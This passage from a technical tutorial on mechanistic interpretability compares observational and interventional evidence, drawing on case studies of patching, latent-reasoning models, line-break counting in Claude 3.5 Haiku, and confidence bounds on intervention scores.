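The planted pathways show which kinds of hidden pathway a check can detect, but not how common such pathways are in ordinary models. Estimating that requires results from the unmodified models, which are only as reliable as the check. In models with planted pathways, the criterion of an HPC above 1 detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence against strong reliance on individual MLP neurons taking out-of-range values at the final token, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations of ordinary values. The test also doesn't clamp attention heads or other positions, and in the two largest models it covers only about half of the later layers.

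The planted pathways may also be easier for DAS to use than natural ones. Liu and Chen set the pathways' strength so that pushing a unit's input one standard deviation past its natural limit usually changed the logit difference by about 3. They also made half the units push towards the answer a successful intervention should produce, or in a random direction if the unit's input carried no information about the answer. With weaker or less helpful pathways, DAS might have used the model's own mechanism more often, as it did for verbs in GPT-2. The 81–100% figure therefore shows that DAS can mostly use the wrong route while appearing to succeed, but it isn't an estimate of how often published results are wrong.

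The meaning of "natural" is also narrow, since Liu and Chen measured the neurons' ranges on the same sentence templates as in the interventions. A value outside a neuron's range on sentences about keys and cabinets may be common on web pages or computer code. The Qwen successes may then depend on activity that the model produces in ordinary operation, but not on this task. Recording the same neurons on a large sample of ordinary text would show whether they reach those values.

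## Combining both kinds of evidence in one investigation

The clamping test raised a suspicion about Qwen that only recordings of the model processing ordinary text can settle. Many investigations alternate this way between edits and recordings. The two kinds of evidence may agree or conflict, and researchers can also combine them to predict something nobody has yet observed.

### When patching confirms a reading

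Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, read an activation by finding the inputs that produce nearly the same one. (This is a different Huang from the one who predicted which answers are right.) If an activation hardly changes when everything in a sentence except the subject changes, it carries the subject and little else. For an activation z recorded on some input, they look for other inputs x whose activation f(x) satisfies

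‖f(x) − z‖ / ‖z‖ ≤ 0.1

and check what these inputs have in common. There are usually too many possible inputs to try them all, so they train a second network to propose likely ones. They then run each proposal through the original network and measure the distance, which catches wrong proposals. The second network may still miss a whole group of inputs, and this would make the activation look more specific than it is.

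The researchers applied the method to a small transformer, with two layers of four attention heads each, that had learned to add three-digit numbers. The model got 98.01% of new sums right. To find the first digit of the answer, it needs the two hundreds digits and any carry from the tens. The researchers examined the heads' outputs at the equals sign. For three heads in the first layer, the matching inputs shared one or both hundreds digits. For the fourth, the matching inputs had the same or similar tens digits. The researchers used these readings and the attention patterns to draw a diagram of which heads pass which digits to the answer.

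They then tested the diagram by patching. To test the routes for the hundreds digits, they ran a second sum with different hundreds digits and copied its head outputs into the original run one at a time, leaving earlier patches in place. They did this once starting with the earliest heads and once starting with the latest. If a later head only passes on what earlier heads supply, patching it should have an effect before those heads are patched but not after. One head in the second layer behaved this way, as the diagram predicted. Patching the first-layer head that carries the tens digits had no effect when only the hundreds digits changed.

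Across all the patching experiments, the most important activation left out of any diagram accounted for 5.92% of the total effect, so Huang and colleagues call the diagrams almost exhaustive. But several omitted activations together could account for more than that.

The diagram also explains the network's mistakes. It shows no reliable route from the ones digits to the first digit of the answer. The first digit depends on the ones digits only when the tens digits add up to 9, because a carry from the ones then reaches the hundreds. For example, 351 + 247 is 598, but 358 + 247 is 605. All of the network's mistakes were on sums of this kind, and it got 80.06% of them right in the test set. About one sum in ten is of this kind, which is consistent with the network's total error rate of 2%. Guessing would get half of them right, so some information about the ones digits does reach the first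 digit, and the researchers occasionally found traces of it in two heads.

Reading and patching can agree and still miss part of how a network works. Another small network counted how often a letter appeared in a string. When the researchers patched from strings with one letter changed, the results supported a simple counting procedure. When they patched from strings that could differ in any way, they found that the network also used the string's length as a clue, since longer strings tend to have higher counts. Changing one letter keeps the length the same, so more patches of the first kind would not have revealed this.

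### When a visible pattern doesn't drive the answer

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer. A latent reasoning model instead feeds a vector from its hidden layers back in as its next input, repeating this several times before it writes the answer. Researchers call these vectors latent thoughts, and some have reported patterns in them that look like reasoning.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests two of these patterns in versions of GPT-2 small with up to six latent thoughts. Two of the versions, Coconut and CODI, are established designs. Coconut's training gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent thoughts, while CODI's compresses the written reasoning into them. The other two, the pause model and Mixed Coconut, are controls. The pause model is trained like Coconut but has no feedback, because it receives learned tokens instead of its own vectors.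 Mixed Coconut keeps the feedback but draws examples from other stages of training 30% of the time.

One task was to follow links through a graph to a target. As Coconut produces more thoughts, it gives more probability to the points that lead to the target. Earlier researchers took this as a sign of breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time. But the pause model, which has no feedback, showed the same pattern, and mixed Coconut showed the opposite pattern even though it has feedback.

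The other task was arithmetic. Earlier researchers had multiplied CODI's thoughts by the output matrix and found intermediate results among the top tokens, as if the model were using a notepad. The pause model's thoughts matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the steps much less closely for later steps.

These comparisons show, without editing any activations, that the patterns aren't specific to feedback. They don't show whether the thoughts affect the answers, so the researchers removed all the thoughts and measured accuracy again.

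| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Mixed Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut shows the search pattern clearly on the graph task, but removing the thoughts hardly changes its accuracy. The researchers also patched thoughts from a clean run into a run on a different problem. On the graph task, this didn't restore any of the clean output. On arithmetic, in Coconut, mixed Coconut and CODI, patching all the thoughts together restored more of the clean output than patching the prompt did. When they repeated the experiments with Llama 3.2 1B, removing the thoughts again had no effect on the graph task, but on arithmetic only CODI's thoughts restored much of the output.

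The results on the graph task are convincing because the two interventions test different things. Removal shows that the models mostly don't need the thoughts, and patching shows that the thoughts can't produce the answer on their own. Both tests could still miss thoughts that work only with the matching prompt, if the model also has another way to reach the answer.

The drops on arithmetic are harder to interpret, because removing the thoughts also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. Mixed Coconut improved by about 8 points without them, perhaps because its training kept including stages with fewer thoughts and more written steps. Some of Coconut's 28-point drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar format. The Llama pause model fell from 26.8% to 3.9% without its learned tokens, even though they are the same for every problem. They may just let the model do more computation. The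 patching results in GPT-2 are better evidence that the thoughts carry information about a particular problem.

In a further experiment, the researchers found the directions in each thought that most affected the model's error, and multiplied the thought's components in those directions by a factor α between 0 and 100. On the graph task, setting α to 0, which removes those components, did no harm. Large values of α changed the answers of Coconut and the pause model more often than scaling random directions did. The researchers conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree, and that even thoughts a model doesn't need have some influence.

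This is weak evidence about ordinary operation, because a thought with one component multiplied by 50 or 100 is almost certainly far outside the natural distribution. The control used the same number of random directions, but its edits weren't necessarily the same size. The length of an edit is |α − 1| times the length of the component, so a subspace that holds more of the thought gets a larger edit. The researchers acknowledge that their interventions can push a model outside its usual distribution, and suggest this may explain a sudden jump at α = 100 in the Llama pause model.

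### From the geometry of counting to a predicted mistake

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Its input doesn't include the length of each token.

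The researchers first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They didn't yet know that the model represents the width of a line separately from the current count, or that it represents the width only at the newline. They found these quantities by building an attribution graph from learned features.

They then recorded activations on prose wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe predicted the current count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance, although the probe's accuracy might suggest that the model stores the count along one direction.

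The weights showed that some attention heads use this curve to compare the current count with the line width. The directions for the two quantities are not very similar in the residual stream, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but one head's query and key matrices align the direction for each count almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full. Other heads do the same at different distances from the end of the line, and together the heads give a precise estimate of the space left.

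The researchers tested this account with two kinds of intervention. When they zeroed the count's subspace in an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline. They also changed the count in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, using

a_patched = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where a is the original activation and μ_c is the average activation for count c. Changing c changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when they edited only the six dimensions. They also set the count at the previous token to 6 less than c so that the two tokens would be consistent. But this is a form of mean-difference patching, which can produce activations that no natural input would.

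The researchers' last test changed the prompt instead of editing activations. They first looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text and found that some of them attend to the characters "@@". These characters appear in git diffs, which list changes to computer code. In a diff, it can make sense to count from the "@@" rather than from the newline. If the heads do the counting, putting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count. The researchers inserted it into their prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to both the "@@" and the newline, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a newline.

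Any odd pair of characters might have had this effect, so they tried 180 others in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs had a large effect, and most of these were also common in code or used as separators. Pairs that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more.

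This test answers the main objection to observation, that a pattern may accompany a behaviour without contributing to it. The researchers used the pattern to predict a mistake they would have had no reason to expect if the pattern were merely correlated with the behaviour. The test also avoids the main objection to interventions, that an edit may activate a pathway that is normally dormant, because the network computed every activation itself from the prompt.

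The input was still unusual, since "@@" rarely appears in a sentence about aluminium. But the heads also attend to "@@" in real diffs, so this response is part of how they ordinarily work. A harder problem is that "@@" might make the text look like code, which could attract the heads and separately make a newline less likely. A researcher could test this by keeping "@@" in the prompt and forcing the heads to use the attention pattern they had without it. If the newline prediction returns, the distraction caused the mistake.

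The study covers one model. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same behaviour in models with published weights and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts newlines.

### A working procedure

These cases suggest an order of work. Line breaking is a useful example because a model might do it by counting characters or, less accurately, tokens.

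1. **Observe the network on ordinary inputs.** The investigator states which inputs she means, records the activations, and runs the same analysis on a control that shouldn't have the mechanism. This could be a network with random weights or one trained without the supposed mechanism. If the control shows the same pattern, as the pause model did, she should drop the claim that the mechanism produces it.
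2. **Write down rival explanations.** She lists at least two that fit the recordings and works out where their predictions differ. In ordinary prose, longer lines have more characters and more tokens, so both explanations may fit. If she can't find any test that would separate them, she should claim only what they have in common.
3. **Choose a test on which they differ.** She tries changing the input first, for example by writing lines with a few very long words. If the model breaks these lines after the usual number of tokens instead of the usual number of characters, it isn't counting characters. If no change to the input can separate the explanations, she edits the activation about which they disagree.
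4. **Vary the intervention.** She uses at least two replacement values and patches in both directions. If an effect appears with zero ablation but not with resampling, the output may depend on something the component supplies on every input. If only denoising or only noising has an effect, other components probably share the work or have to act together with this one, and she should patch them as a group.
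5. **Check for unnatural states.** She compares the edited activation and the later ones with natural activations that she kept aside, and makes a control edit of the same size. She should stop treating the result as evidence about ordinary operation if the control edit works equally well, or if the effect disappears when she returns later units to their natural range. Clamping can itself disturb the network, so she should also test it on natural runs. Passing a distance check isn't enough, since such checks often failed to detect successes that used the wrong mechanism.
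6. **Predict behaviour on new inputs.** She writes down the predictions before running the network, including at least one mistake that the rival explanations don't predict. If the mistake doesn't happen, her explanation is wrong or incomplete, however well the interventions worked.

The last step can't replace the earlier ones, because in the bracket study a head could help predict a network's rule without helping to carry it out. If she finds an unnatural state at step 5, she goes back to step 3 and chooses another intervention, and if a prediction fails at step 6, she looks for another explanation. If she stops early, she can still make one of the weaker claims in the earlier table, such as that a property is decodable.

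### How many interventions are enough

An intervention score is an average over a limited number of runs, so it also has sampling error. Asiaee gives methods for calculating how far the average might be from its true value over the stated inputs and interventions. These methods require each run's score to lie between 0 and 1.

If the researcher fixes the number of runs, n, in advance, she can use Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average is within

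√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value. For 2,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.03.

The bound no longer holds if she keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check adds another chance of error. A confidence sequence allows for this by holding at every sample size at once. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible stopping points, assigning 6δ/(π²n²) to the check after n runs. After 2,000 runs, this widens the margin from 0.03 to about 0.07.

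A second version works like a series of bets and gives much narrower margins when the scores vary little. For each possible true average m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the scores will be above or below m. After scores B₁ to B_n, the gambler has

K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(B_n − m)),

where each stake λ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the researcher can therefore rule out any m for which the gambler reaches 20 units. Suppose every score is 0.97 and the stake is always 0.5. The gambler betting against an average of 0.90 multiplies the money by 1.035 each time, and passes 20 units after 88 runs.

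Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. The score was the circuit's denoising effect, which averaged 0.972 for a circuit of 13 heads. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish, with 95% confidence, that the true average was at least 0.90, while the simpler confidence sequence needed 1,875. For a threshold of 0.95, the betting method needed 357 runs, and 2,000 runs were not enough for the simpler method.

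A researcher who tests many components and reports the best needs a stricter bound, because one of them may score well by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of components tested. With δ = 0.05 and all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, she would use 0.05/144 for each head.

She may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. This would bias an ordinary average, but she can correct for it by weighting the scores. If one type of patch makes up 10% of the stated distribution but 40% of her sample, each of its scores gets a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the others get 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. In Asiaee's experiments, establishing a high score usually took longer with this kind of sampling.

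None of these bounds shows that the circuit is the mechanism. A circuit with only three heads scored 0.964 on the same test, and 110 runs of betting were enough to establish that its score was above 0.90. Both results can be correct, because restoring the three name movers also restores what earlier heads contributed to them. The score also counts effects above 1 as 1 and effects below 0 as 0, so it doesn't show when a patch overshoots or makes the answer worse.

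The result also depends on the stated interventions. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance, they agreed 68.9% of the time. More runs would make either number more precise, but they wouldn't show which swap rate is closer to anything the network ordinarily does. They also wouldn't reveal a hidden pathway. If a DAS direction gave the right answer 90% of the time through a planted pathway, more runs would only narrow the margin of error around 90%.
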